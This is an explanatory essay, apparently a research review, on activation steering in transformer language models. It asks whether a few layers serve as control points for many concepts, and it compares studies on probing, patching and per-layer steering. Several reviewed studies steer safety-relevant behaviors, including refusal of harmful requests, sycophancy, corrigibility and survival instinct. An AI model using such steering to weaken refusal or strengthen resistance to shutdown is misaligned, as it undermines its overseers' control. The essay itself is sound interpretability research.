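# Why a few layers of a language model serve as control points for many behaviors

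## Layers, the residual stream and three ways to locate a concept

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Nearly all such models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of similar layers, often a few dozen. Researchers can change what a model writes without retraining it by adding a vector to its internal state partway up the stack. This is called steering, and a suitable vector can make the text more cheerful, more honest or more likely to mention weddings. Steering works much better at some layers than at others, and the layers where it works well seem to be roughly the same for many largely unrelated concepts. A layer or narrow band of layers where steering works well for many such concepts is called a control point. It is not obvious what makes a layer a control point, or whether some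 of the apparent agreement across concepts comes from how researchers measure it.

### One vector per token

Before the first layer, the model turns each token into a vector, the token's embedding. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, this vector has 4,096 entries. Each layer then computes an update and adds it to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and their description has become the usual one.

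A layer makes its update in two steps. Attention comes first and brings in information from the streams of the current token and all earlier tokens. A small feed-forward network follows, which works only on the token's own vector, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) sets out. Write $h_\ell$ for the stream as it leaves layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ for what attention adds there and $m_\ell$ for what the feed-forward network adds. Then

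$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Numbering starts at 0, and at layer 0 the embedding $e$ takes the place of $h_{\ell-1}$. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, unroll this into a sum:

$$h_\ell = e + \sum_{k=0}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

The stream at any layer is thus the embedding plus everything that the layers so far have added. (The formula leaves out a normalization step, which rescales the stream before each layer uses it.)

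The layers are connected only by the residual stream, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) calls the unique channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. Anything that layer 5 produces and layer 20 uses must therefore be in the stream at every layer in between, even if none of those layers uses it. At any depth, the streams of all the tokens together contain all the information available to the layers above.

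The bottleneck explains why steering is possible at any layer, but not why some layers are better control points than others, because it exists at layer 3 and layer 30 as much as at any layer between them. The bottleneck also consists of the streams of all tokens together. If an experimenter changes the stream of a single token, attention in later layers can still bring in the old information from the other tokens.

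Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, that output stays there unless a later layer removes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. The same is true of a vector that an experimenter adds. It can reach the model's output directly, as one more term in the sum, and it can also change what later layers compute.

The residual stream has no preferred axes. One could rotate the whole space, and the matrices that act on it, without changing the model's behavior. There is therefore no reason to expect a concept to sit in one entry of the vector, and researchers mostly look for it as a direction. The linear representation hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a direction, and that the size of the stream's component along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues consider the hypothesis a useful approximation with known counterexamples.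 Steering with a single vector depends on the approximation being good enough for the concept being steered.

Models differ in their number of layers, so the same layer number can correspond to different depths in different models. Relative depth is the layer number divided by the number of the last layer, or $\ell/(L-1)$ in a model with $L$ layers, and runs from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last. Layer 13 of a 32-layer model has relative depth 13/31, about 0.42. Raj (2026) uses the same measure in *How Far Can You Steer?* to compare three 32-layer models with Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers. The closest match to layer 13 in Qwen2.5 7B is layer 11, at 11/27, about 0.41.

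Relative depth is less precise than it looks. Some researchers count layers from 1, and some add their vector at a layer's input while others add it at the output. Either difference can shift a result by one layer, which is 0.03 in a 32-layer model and almost 0.07 in a 16-layer one. This matters little for a band that covers a quarter of the model, but it can seriously weaken a claim that results agree within a few hundredths. Also, when all the models are about equally deep, relative depth and layer number make nearly the same predictions. Layer 13 of Qwen2.5 7B, for example, is at 0.48, not far from 0.42. Only a comparison of models with very different depths can show which is the right measure.

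### Reading, copying and adding joy

Suppose we want to know where in a model the concept "joy" is. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, a study of models that take in text, sound and images. They collected 375 samples of five emotions, including joy, in those three media. The question of where a concept is can mean at least three things, and each has its own method.

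Probing is an attempt to read joy off the stream. The experimenter runs the model on joyful and other texts, records the activations at layer $\ell$, and trains a simple classifier, the probe, to tell the two groups apart:

$$p(\text{joy}) = \sigma(w \cdot h_\ell + b)$$

Here $w$ is a learned direction, $b$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. We train a separate probe for each layer and plot its accuracy on new texts against depth. High accuracy at a layer means that a weighted sum can extract information about joy from that layer.

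High probe accuracy does not mean that the model uses the information. The probe may have picked up something that correlates with joy, such as exclamation marks. A very flexible probe may even fit noise, so careful experimenters also train it on randomly assigned labels and subtract the accuracy it reaches there. More importantly, information stays in the stream until something removes it, so a probe can still detect joy long after the last layer that used it. Low accuracy is not conclusive either, because the information may be present in a form that a simple probe misses.

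An experimenter can also test whether the model uses what the probe found by removing the stream's component along $w$ and letting the model continue. Barez and colleagues call this amnesic probing. If the output becomes less joyful, the model was relying on something along that direction. If the output doesn't change, the model may still have used the information but had a second copy elsewhere.

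Activation patching is a more direct test of what the output depends on. Take a story about a child's first steps and another about a funeral, and ask the model after each to name the emotion. During the run on the funeral story, replace the last token's vector at layer $\ell$ with the vector from the same place in the happy run, and let the remaining layers finish. If the answer changes to joy, the output depends on something at that place. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, ran this kind of experiment on several model families. They copied five neighboring layers at a time, because in larger models fewer layers often failed to transfer the emotion. A common score is the share of the difference that the copy recovers:

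$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{funeral}}}{M_{\text{happy}} - M_{\text{funeral}}}$$

where $M$ could be the model's preference for the answer "joy" over "grief". A value of 0 means that the copy had no effect, and 1 that it moved the output all the way. The score can also leave this range, and it becomes unstable when the two original runs hardly differ.

A successful patch does not isolate joy, because the copied vector also contains much other information. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), copying activations from a text about one emotion into a run on a text about another succeeded in all 17 pairs. The study interprets this as the copy carrying over the presence of strong feeling, while the model inferred the specific emotion from the text it was processing. Copying only the component along a probe's direction makes the test more specific. The result also depends on the layer.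 At the last layers, patching routinely succeeds, as Tak and colleagues note, because the last token's stream by then contains nearly everything that determines the next word. At early layers, it can fail even though joy is present in the model, if the relevant information is still in other tokens' streams.

Steering is the method for finding out what one can change. The usual steering vector is a difference of means, here the average activation at layer $\ell$ over joyful samples minus the average over neutral ones:

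$$v_\ell = \text{mean}(h_\ell \mid \text{joy}) - \text{mean}(h_\ell \mid \text{neutral})$$

The experimenter then adds it, times a coefficient $\alpha$, while the model is writing about something else:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$$

A negative coefficient pushes away from joy. The choice of comparison also matters. Wang and colleagues subtract a neutral average, so their joy vector may include whatever emotional samples have in common. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories for 171 emotion words. They subtracted the average across all the emotions, which removes most of what the emotions share. They use each resulting vector both as a probe to detect an emotion and as a steering vector.

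The coefficient alone is a poor measure of how hard one pushes, because the stream's length (in the geometric sense, the size of the vector) changes with depth and from model to model. Relative strength corrects for this. It is the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the stream at that layer, $r_\ell$:

$$\eta = \frac{|\alpha| \, \lVert v_\ell \rVert}{r_\ell}$$

An added vector of length 6 has a relative strength of 0.12 where the stream has length 50, but only 0.03 where the stream has length 200. Differences between layers tested at a fixed coefficient can therefore reflect differences in relative strength. Wang and colleagues avoid this by scaling the joy vector to the stream's length at each layer. In their main experiments, the added vector is 12% as long as the stream.

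They then use a separate classifier to rate the generated text for joy, with and without the vector, and average the difference over a set of neutral prompts. They repeat each condition with a random vector of equal length. Without this random-direction control, they could not distinguish the effect of joy from the effect of disturbing the model at a sensitive place. Raj adds a stricter check that uses vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels.

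Steering shows that adding a given vector at a given layer changes the output in a certain way. Barez and colleagues take that as evidence of causal influence but warn against reading it as an explanation, since the vector may affect several features at once or work through a pathway that the model does not ordinarily use for joy. So a layer can be a good place to change joy without being where the model normally determines whether a text is joyful. Under these definitions, the most readable layer, the layer the output most depends on and the most steerable layer need not be the same.

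### From "middle layers" to three claims

Experimenters look for the best steering layer by testing layers at different depths. Raj first tries every layer with coefficients of +1 and −1, then tests the nine layers around the best one with a finer set of coefficients. Raj picks the layer with the largest combined gain in both directions, and considers damage to the model's other abilities only afterwards, when choosing the coefficient. Someone who weighed that damage from the start might well pick another layer. The best layer is often not much better than its neighbors, so it is usually safer to speak of a band of layers. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) found the effect spread over five adjacent layers and therefore steers all five.

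Researchers expected this band to lie in the middle of the model before most of the evidence for it existed. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, made steering vectors from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" minus "Hate", and reported that middle layers work best, "as expected from past work". That work was by Subramani and colleagues (2022), who had searched for steering vectors by gradient descent, and by Mini and colleagues (2023). But Turner and colleagues also tested one vector, "weddings", across the layers of the 48-layer model GPT-2-XL, and the results fit the expectation badly. The vector already worked at the first layer, was most effective at layer 6, a relative depth of about 0.13, and then declined. At layer 6, more than 90% of the completions contained wedding words, compared with about 2% without the vector.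 A topic measured by counting words may be a special case, and one sweep is weak evidence. Still, the expectation can mislead researchers if they search only the middle layers because of it, since they will then find their best layers there even if others work better.

To say that language models have control points is really to make three claims, and it is easy to slide from one to the next:

- (a) Within one model, the best steering layers of unrelated concepts cluster.
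- (b) Across models, the clusters fall at the same relative depth.
- (c) The cause is a property of the site and not of each concept.

Concepts can cluster in one band of layers within each model even if that band differs from model to model. Raj's results point somewhat that way, with a later band in Qwen2.5 than in the other three models. Conversely, if joy steers best at the same relative depth in several models, we have learned something only about joy. We would need the same result for refusal, weddings and many other concepts before calling that depth a control point. Sadness would hardly count as a second case, because it is so closely related to joy.

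Claim (c) is the hardest to establish because it could be false even if (a) and (b) are true. If models happen to form all the concepts that researchers like to test, such as emotions, honesty and refusal, by the middle layers, each vector might work best there for a separate reason. The common site would then reflect the choice of concepts. Or if everyone uses the same coefficient at every layer while the norm of the residual stream grows with depth, steering would change late layers proportionally less, and part of the cluster would be an artifact of the fixed coefficient. Researchers on brain stimulation face a similar problem when they look for a hub target, a single site that helps patients with different disorders. If the site is the cause, concepts that a model forms at different depths should still steer best at the same layers, and altering those layers should move the best site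 for all of them together.

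## How far the best steering layers agree across concepts and models

Testing claim (a), that unrelated concepts steer best at neighboring layers of one model, requires steering several concepts at every layer of that model. Testing claim (b), that the cluster lies at the same relative depth in every model, requires repeating the scan in models that differ in depth and training. Full scans take a lot of compute because each combination of model, layer, concept and coefficient needs its own runs, so many researchers choose a layer at the start and keep it.

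### Seven behaviors in four models

Raj ran a scan that bears on both claims. It covered seven behaviors from Rimsky and colleagues (2024): sycophancy (siding with the user's stated opinion), refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, myopic reward (preferring an immediate reward to a better one later) and coordination with other AI systems. Rimsky and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition, a version of the difference of means. The experimenter writes out each question twice, once with an answer that shows the behavior and once with the opposite answer, and averages the difference in activations over many such pairs.

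Raj used between 204 and 900 pairs per behavior and built a separate vector at every layer of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. To score a layer, Raj gave the model new questions with two answer options and recorded the share of probability on the option showing the behavior. Raj compared layers on this score in two passes, first all layers with coefficients of +1 and −1, then the nine around the best layer with coefficients from −2 to 2.

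Within each model, the best steering layers are close together. In Llama 2, layer 13 was best for five behaviors, layer 12 for sycophancy and layer 11 for survival instinct. In Mistral, layer 13 was best for six behaviors and layer 15 for survival instinct. Llama 3.1 has the widest spread, from layer 12 to layer 16, but layer 13 was best for four behaviors. In Qwen2.5, layer 18 was best for five behaviors, and layers 17 and 19 for the other two.

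The best layers would rarely cluster this closely by chance. If seven best layers were drawn independently and uniformly from the middle half of a 32-layer model, all seven would fall within five consecutive layers, as in Llama 3.1, about once in 350 tries. They would fall within three, as in Llama 2 and Mistral, about once in 9,000 tries.

The small remaining differences in best layer look more like noise, or quirks of individual models, than depths specific to each behavior. A behavior that needed later layers should have a late best layer in every model, but survival instinct has the earliest best layer in Llama 2 and the latest in Mistral and Qwen2.5. The best layer for sycophancy is one layer earlier than for most behaviors in Llama 2 and three layers later in Llama 3.1.

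So claim (a) holds for these seven behaviors, but "unrelated" is too strong a word for them. Four concern how an advanced AI would treat its own goals, its overseers or other AI systems. More importantly, all seven tests take the vector from the token that carries the answer and score the model's preference between two written options. Layer 13 might simply be where these models choose between two options, whatever the options are about.

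A scan with free text could separate the two explanations. Raj tested free text, but only at layers and coefficients already chosen using multiple-choice questions. An AI judge rated the responses from 0 to 4. For sycophancy, the average rating was 1.35 with the vector subtracted, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with the vector added, so the effect carried over to free text. The effect did not carry over for hallucination, where the average rating was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 whether the vector was added or subtracted. The best layer for steering multiple-choice answers is evidently not always a good layer for steering free text.

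Claim (b) has much weaker support. The best layers lie at relative depths of 0.35 to 0.52 in the three Llama and Mistral models, but at 0.63 to 0.70 in Qwen2.5. The agreement among the first three is weak evidence for a shared relative depth, because all three have 32 layers and a residual stream with 4,096 entries. "Steer at layer 13" describes them just as well as "steer at a relative depth of 0.42". Only Qwen2.5, which has 28 layers, could distinguish these rules, and it fits neither. The fixed layer number predicts layer 13 and the fixed relative depth predicts layer 11, but most behaviors steered best at layer 18. A fixed distance from the last layer doesn't fit either, since 18 layers follow layer 13 in the other models and only nine follow layer 18 in Qwen2.5.

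Raj scanned with raw coefficients, so relative strength varied with depth, which may have changed which layers steered best. In a side experiment that avoids this problem, Raj fixed relative strength at 0.20, steered each behavior at seven depths from 0.25 to 0.75, and measured how far the other six behaviors moved. The average movement peaked at about 0.036 near depth 0.42, compared with 0.006 to 0.016 at the other depths, so unequal strength alone doesn't explain why this depth stands out. But the average pools all four models, and the three with 32 layers could produce the peak by themselves. We would also expect strong spillover between behaviors if the vectors at this depth shared a component related to answering multiple-choice questions.

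At the selected settings, Raj's vectors raised or lowered the target behavior by 0.124 on average on new questions. Random vectors of equal length and vectors computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect, so the change depends on the direction of Raj's vectors. But Raj ran these controls only at the selected layers, so they don't establish whether the model is also more sensitive to random vectors there than elsewhere.

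### Deeper models, and faces instead of text

Raj's models are too similar in depth to show clearly whether the best layer depends on relative depth or layer number. In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested every layer of the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter Llama 2 models, which differ enough in depth, with 32, 40 and 80 layers. They used multiple-choice questions, following Rimsky and colleagues, but only for refusal. Steering worked best at about 0.4 of the layer count in all three models, near layers 13, 16 and 32. If layer number mattered instead, the largest model would also peak near layer 13, at a relative depth of only 0.16.

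Within the Llama 2 family, relative depth is the better rule. The best layer in the smallest model also matches the one Raj found there for refusal. Still, these results cover one behavior, and Ali and colleagues warn that other topics may peak elsewhere. The peak also gets lower as the models grow, which makes it harder to locate. Their fitted curve puts the largest change at about 0.21 for 7 billion parameters, 0.09 for 13 billion and 0.08 for 70 billion. The smallest model also gives some idea of the measurement error, because its best layers for positive and negative coefficients differ by two, or 0.06 in relative depth, although the vectors come from the same examples.

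In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered models that take both images and text as input. They added vectors for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise while the model described how a person felt from a photo of their face. At each layer, the added vector was half as long as the residual stream vector, so the relative strength was the same across layers. The scan by Wang, Dang and colleagues that includes sound also keeps relative strength equal. Xing, Liu and colleagues scored each layer by the rise in the log-probability of the injected emotion minus the average change for the other five, which removes any effect that raises all emotion words equally.

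The strongest effects again came in the first half of the model or at its midpoint. Qwen3-VL (36 layers) responded well across relative depths from 0.25 to 0.50, while InternVL3.5 (36 layers) peaked at 0.50 and Ministral 3 (34 layers) at 0.41. All three responded more weakly at the deepest layer tested, so the late band in Qwen2.5 does not appear in every Qwen model. InternVL3.5 is built on a Qwen3 language model, so the three models are not fully independent.

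Part of this pattern follows from where Xing and colleagues add the vector. They change only the streams of the image tokens, so attention in later layers has to carry the change to the token where the model gives its answer. A vector added at the output of the last layer could not affect the answer, whatever the concept. The scan therefore measures the effects of layer and token position together, and the method itself causes part of the curve's fall toward the end. Xing and colleagues also average over the six emotions, so their curves cannot show whether anger and happiness have the same best layer. Their results bear on claim (b) for emotions as a group but not on claim (a).

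### Evidence for other depths

In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) cover many more concepts, 512 in total, in five classes: fears, moods, personas, kinds of expert and people who love a particular place. To bring out a concept, they put an instruction such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage" before a general statement and ask the model for its thoughts.

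Their evidence about depth is indirect. For each layer, they measure the attention from a token near the end of the prompt to the instruction, and compare it with the results of shuffling the attention values 500 times. A layer's concept enrichment score is how often the real attention is significantly higher, averaged over prompts and attention heads. A high score means that the layer brings in information from the instruction, but does not by itself mean that a vector added there will work well.

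In Llama 3.1 8B, scores were highest from layer 4 to layer 19 and near zero in the first and last few layers. Fears, moods and love of places had similar profiles, while experts and personas varied more. The similarity is weaker evidence of agreement than the count of 512 concepts suggests, because instructions within a class often differ by only a word or two. In Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, scores for personas and places were high in two ranges, layers 9 to 39 and layers 64 to 74. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, high scores appeared mainly in the later layers.

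Davarmanesh and colleagues call the pattern in the larger models strikingly different. For Llama, some of the difference disappears when layers are compared by relative depth. The high-scoring region runs from 0.13 to 0.61 in the small model, and the first hump runs from 0.11 to 0.49 in the large one. The main difference is the large model's second hump, from 0.81 to 0.94. The high scores in Qwen2.5's late layers fit Raj's result for a smaller model of the same family. Qwen2.5's best layers come later than Llama's on two very different measures, so multiple-choice scoring is unlikely to explain the gap.

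In a steering test on 25 of the concepts, adding vectors at the highest-scoring layers worked much better than adding them at the lowest-scoring ones. But the best results came from steering every layer except the first in the 8B model, and about 70 of the 80 layers in the 70B model, although steering roughly half did nearly as well. The benefit of steering so many layers suggests that control isn't confined to a narrow band.

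However, this comparison favors large sets of layers. The vectors all have length 1, and the largest coefficient for the 8B model was 4, so steering a single layer adds a vector of length 4 at most. Steering 31 layers at even the smallest coefficient, 0.6, adds vectors whose lengths sum to 18.6. Narrow bands may have done worse because they were steered less strongly. Testing this would require comparing one layer with many at the same total effect on unrelated text, or at the same damage to the model's other abilities.

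*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) seems to be the clearest case against claim (a). Azizi and colleagues steered three of Raj's four models toward positive sentiment, honest disagreement with misconceptions (the opposite of sycophancy), respectful replies to provocative prompts, and refusal of harmful requests. In Mistral, the best layer was 8 for refusal, 15 for sentiment, 19 for sycophancy and 21 for toxicity, whereas Raj's best layers in the same model all lie between 13 and 15. Across the three models, Azizi and colleagues' best layers range from 0.26 to 0.78 in relative depth. They conclude that different concepts become separable from surface features at different depths.

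But they tested only three layers for each task and model, and the three varied by task. In Mistral, they tested layers 19, 20 and 21 for sycophancy and layers 8, 10 and 12 for refusal. The best layers they found for these two tasks therefore had to be at least seven apart, regardless of where steering worked best. Neither set included layer 13, where Raj found the peak for both behaviors.

Azizi and colleagues also answer a somewhat different question. They compare layers using a reduced steering vector rather than the plain difference of means. To get it, they estimate how sharply the model's behavior reacts to small changes of the steering vector in each direction, and keep only the part of the vector along the directions with the weakest reactions. Their best layer is the one where this reduced vector pushes the fewest inputs the wrong way. This criterion is reasonable because, as they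 report, Tan and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary contrastive vectors push 30 to 50% of inputs the wrong way, which an average like Raj's can hide.

Even at the best of the three layers, steering had the wrong effect on at least half of the inputs in six of the twelve combinations of task and model, so "best layer" means little in those cases. The vectors may also be noisier than Raj's, since they come from 20 pairs of examples per task instead of 204 or more. The wide scatter is therefore weak evidence that concepts need different layers, but it doesn't support claim (a) either.

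One result from multilingual steering fits less well with a preference for middle layers. Wang and Koehn (2026), in *Strengthening Target-Language Features*, tried to improve a model's answers in languages such as Swahili and Thai by strengthening the features associated with the question's language. They tested each of the 48 layers of Gemma 3 12B on XCOPA, a benchmark in which the model picks the more plausible of two causes or effects. Layer 6 gave the largest average gain over nine languages, 13.9 percentage points, and layer 47, the last, gave 13.4. With 100 validation questions per language, the difference is four or five questions out of 900.

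The gain at the last layer has a simple explanation that could not apply in the middle. Wang and Koehn add the vector $v$ to the last token of the prompt, and no further layer follows. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the directions along which the output layer reads off the scores of the two answer labels. The model prefers the first label if

$$(w_1 - w_2) \cdot h + \alpha \, (w_1 - w_2) \cdot v > 0$$

The final normalization rescales the sum but does not change its sign. For a given language, the second term is the same for every question, so steering at layer 47 can only move the threshold between the two labels by a constant. This would help a model that leans too far toward one label, and the unsteered model was right on only 54.5% of the test questions, where guessing gives 50%. By the same reasoning, late layers should often do well when the score depends on a single word, because a vector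 added there can raise that word's score directly.

At layer 6, the vector passes through 41 more layers, so the gain there may have a different cause. The "weddings" vector of Turner and colleagues also worked best at layer 6 in GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers too. A model can often recognize a text's topic or language from individual words, so perhaps such concepts can steer well at earlier layers than behaviors like sycophancy do, but two cases from different models are not enough to tell.

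The table puts these results on one scale, with layers numbered from 0. Ali et al. and Xing et al. divide by the number of layers rather than by the last layer's index, which changes their values by no more than about 0.02.

| Study | Model (layers) | Concepts | Layers tested | Best relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raj | Llama 2 7B (32) | 7 behaviors | all | 0.35–0.42 |
| Raj | Llama 3.1 8B (32) | 7 behaviors | all | 0.39–0.52 |
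| Raj | Mistral 7B (32) | 7 behaviors | all | 0.42–0.48 |
| Raj | Qwen2.5 7B (28) | 7 behaviors | all | 0.63–0.70 |
| Ali and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, 13B, 70B (32, 40, 80) | refusal | all | about 0.4 at each size |
| Xing and colleagues | Qwen3-VL 8B (36) | 6 emotions, averaged | selected depths | 0.25–0.50 |
| Xing and colleagues | InternVL3.5 8B (36) | 6 emotions, averaged | selected depths | 0.50 |
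| Xing and colleagues | Ministral 3 8B (34) | 6 emotions, averaged | selected depths | 0.41 |
| Turner and colleagues | GPT-2-XL (48) | weddings | sweep | 0.13 |
| Wang and Koehn | Gemma 3 12B (48) | language of the question | all | 0.13 and 1.00 |
| Azizi and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B (32) | 4 tasks | 3 per task | 0.32–0.65 |
| Azizi and colleagues | Mistral 7B (32) | 4 tasks | 3 per task | 0.26–0.68 |
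| Azizi and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B (28) | 4 tasks | 3 per task | 0.37–0.78 |
| Davarmanesh and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B (32) | 512 concepts | all, by attention score | 0.13–0.61 |
| Davarmanesh and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B (80) | personas and places | all, by attention score | 0.11–0.49 and 0.81–0.94 |

Seven of the nine models in the first eight rows have a best depth between 0.35 and 0.52, and another, Qwen3-VL, has a broad region that overlaps this range. But most of these models are from the Llama and Mistral families, and only Raj's rows compare several behaviors within one model.

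### How the choice of layers can create agreement

Counting papers that steer middle layers would suggest much more agreement than the table shows, because many of them never tested other layers. Davarmanesh and colleagues describe the choice of layers in earlier work as generally arbitrary. For example, one widely used approach steers blocks 8 to 32 of Llama 2 7B, while other researchers steer nearly all blocks. Davarmanesh and colleagues also cite eight papers, including one by Rimsky and colleagues, for the view that middle layers work best in small models. The strength of that evidence depends on how many of the eight papers compared layers across the whole model. If a group steers layer 13 because an earlier group found it best, success shows that layer 13 works, but not that it works better than other layers.

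In their main experiments, Xing and colleagues steer at about two-thirds of a model's depth, to match the layers at which they compare emotion vectors between models. Steering succeeded there in all three models, and also in two larger Gemma 3 models with 48 and 62 layers. Because they chose this depth for the comparison, its success in five models of very different depth does not show that it is the best place to steer emotions. In their layer scan, the effect at this depth was about 28% below the maximum in Qwen3-VL, 18% below in InternVL3.5 and 47% below in Ministral 3. They did not report a scan for the Gemma models, so the best layers in those models remain unknown.

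Wang and Koehn did a full scan of the layers and chose the last one, layer 47, although layer 6 did slightly better. They preferred "the last layer" because it is a rule that applies to models of any depth. They then steered Qwen2.5 7B at its last layer as well and gained 3.3 points on XCOPA. This shows that the last layer of Qwen2.5 can be useful, but not that it is the best one. They also chose the layer using XCOPA alone and kept it for two further benchmarks, where the gains in Gemma were smaller, at 4.1 and 7.8 points. Because they used the same layer for every task, their results don't show whether the best layer is the same across tasks.

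The available tools can also restrict which layers researchers steer. Wang and Koehn find their language features with sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a small number of active features. Each autoencoder works for one layer of one model. Gemma 3 12B has ready-made autoencoders for every layer, so they could scan them all. When a model has autoencoders for only a few layers, researchers who rely on them have to steer at those layers. If the people who trained the autoencoders chose middle layers because they expected those to be the most interesting, later papers that use them will steer at middle layers too.

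Coarse grids can make agreement look higher or lower than it is. If two groups each test an early, a middle and a late layer, two unrelated concepts will still agree one time in three, and peaks at relative depths of 0.40 and 0.60 may both be recorded as "middle". If the candidate layers differ between concepts, as in Azizi and colleagues' work, the grid can create disagreement instead. Raj's scan is much finer, but its second pass covers only nine layers. The scan would miss a layer that needs a coefficient of 2 to work well if that layer did poorly at 1 in the first pass and was more than four layers from that pass's best layer.

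Agreement also depends, less obviously, on which token the vector comes from. Davarmanesh and colleagues compared vectors from four tokens at the end of the prompt in Llama 3.1 8B, steering the same layers each time. They could steer 74.5% of the fears with vectors from the marker that opens the header of the assistant's turn, but only 10.3% with vectors from the marker that closes the header. For moods, they could steer 72.5% with the opening marker and 99.0% with the closing one. A concept can therefore seem impossible to steer because its vector came from the wrong token.

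The most useful token can change from layer to layer, so Davarmanesh and colleagues choose it anew at each layer. A scan that always uses the same token partly measures the depth at which that token carries the concept. If a study takes all its vectors from the same token, their best layers may agree for that reason. Raj takes all seven vectors from the token that carries the answer. Repeating that scan with vectors from another token would test claim (c) and take fairly little compute. If the layer itself makes steering effective, the best layers should stay the same.

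Even a perfect scan wouldn't show how much steering weakens away from the best layer if it reported only the best layer for each concept. Two concepts whose best layers are four apart may steer almost equally well at either one, while two whose best layers are adjacent may each lose half their effect at the other's. A more useful figure would be the share of its maximum effect that each concept keeps when steered at the other concepts' best layers. A control point would be a layer where this share is high for nearly all concepts. The closest existing figures are the losses of 18 to 47% that Xing and colleagues found at their default layer, but these are averages over six related emotions, at a layer that nobody had chosen for its effect.

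## Where a concept is easiest to read and where it is easiest to change

Many researchers use probes to choose which layer to steer, because a full steering scan takes so much compute. They can train probes for every layer after running the model only once on each example text. An early example is inference-time intervention, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023 to make models more truthful. They trained a probe on each attention head (one of the parallel units in a layer's attention step) and steered the heads with the most accurate probes, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. *Stories in Space* (2026) steers at layer 9 because probes for all of its concepts perform close to their best there. Steering that layer alone did not change the model's behavior, but steering a range of layers did.

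The practice relies on the assumption that a concept is easiest to change where it is easiest to read. This is plausible because the steering vector comes from the same activations as the probe. If joyful and neutral texts look alike at some layer, the difference of their means is mostly noise, so a concept probably has to be readable at a layer before a difference of means can steer it there. But the most readable layer does not necessarily steer best. If it did, control points would simply be layers where many concepts are easy to read, which would answer claim (c).

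### Information that a model holds but does not use

A probe can succeed by reading information that the model doesn't use. For example, suppose two features of the stream differ between joyful and neutral texts. Feature $x_1$ measures how happy the events are, and feature $x_2$ reflects the number of exclamation marks. Both average 1 higher in joyful texts. Within each group, $x_1$ has a variance of 1 and $x_2$ has a variance of 1/16. Only $x_1$ affects how cheerful the model's continuation is.

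If the features vary independently and follow normal distributions, the best linear probe weights each feature by its difference in means divided by its variance:

$$w \propto \left(\tfrac{1}{1}, \tfrac{1}{1/16}\right) = (1, 16)$$

This probe classifies 98% of texts correctly, almost entirely by their exclamation marks. Without $x_1$, its accuracy would fall by less than half a percentage point. But adding a vector of length 1 along $w$ raises $x_1$ by only 0.06, so it hardly makes the text more cheerful. The difference of means, $(1, 1)$, classifies only 83% of texts correctly, but adding a vector of length 1 along it raises $x_1$ by 0.71, over eleven times as much.

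At a later layer, after the last component that reads $x_1$, both features are still in the stream, so the probe is still right 98% of the time, but neither vector affects the text. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls representations "epiphenomenal" when they are present in the activations but don't affect the output.

In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) trained probes to identify a speaker's sex from the activations of three speech recognition models. The best probes scored 0.92 to 0.94, where guessing would score 0.50. A good transcript should not depend on the speaker's sex, and steering suggests that it mostly doesn't. In one model, adding a vector to the activations for recordings of male speakers raised the share that the next layer's probe classified as female from 8% to 99.9%, but the word error rate rose only from 36.76% to 36.88%.

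Information can also be readable at layers too early for steering to work. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, studied prompts with one-word answers, such as "Paris is the capital of", in the 26-layer model Gemma 2 2B. At every layer, including layer 0, a trained probe was over 93% accurate at telling prompts with a chosen answer from other prompts. Yet steering toward that answer at early layers had no effect. Presumably the probe can use the words of the prompt long before the model has computed the answer.

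For five types of question, the best steering layers in this model were 22 to 24, at relative depths of 0.88 to 0.96. Vectors at layer 22 could redirect completions about London to Paris, but vectors at the middle layer could not. These results are evidence against a middle band of layers that works for every concept. However, Billa scores the probability of a single word, and that kind of score favors late layers, as Wang and Koehn's scan also suggested.

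### Emotions in three multimodal models

Wang and colleagues tested the assumption behind probe-based selection in Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4-Multimodal and MiniCPM-o 4.5. In Qwen2.5-Omni, they steered each of the 28 layers separately toward joy, anger and sadness, at two relative strengths, and generated 16,800 texts. To isolate the emotion, they removed from each steering vector the two directions along which their samples varied most. Plain differences of means, without this step, steered joy about equally well.

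When the scan was repeated in the other two models, the best steering layer in each model was at least seven layers away from the best probing layer.

| Model (layers) | Best steering layer (relative depth) | Best probing layer (relative depth) | Correlation of the two curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni (28) | 20 (0.74) | 27 (1.00) | 0.45 |
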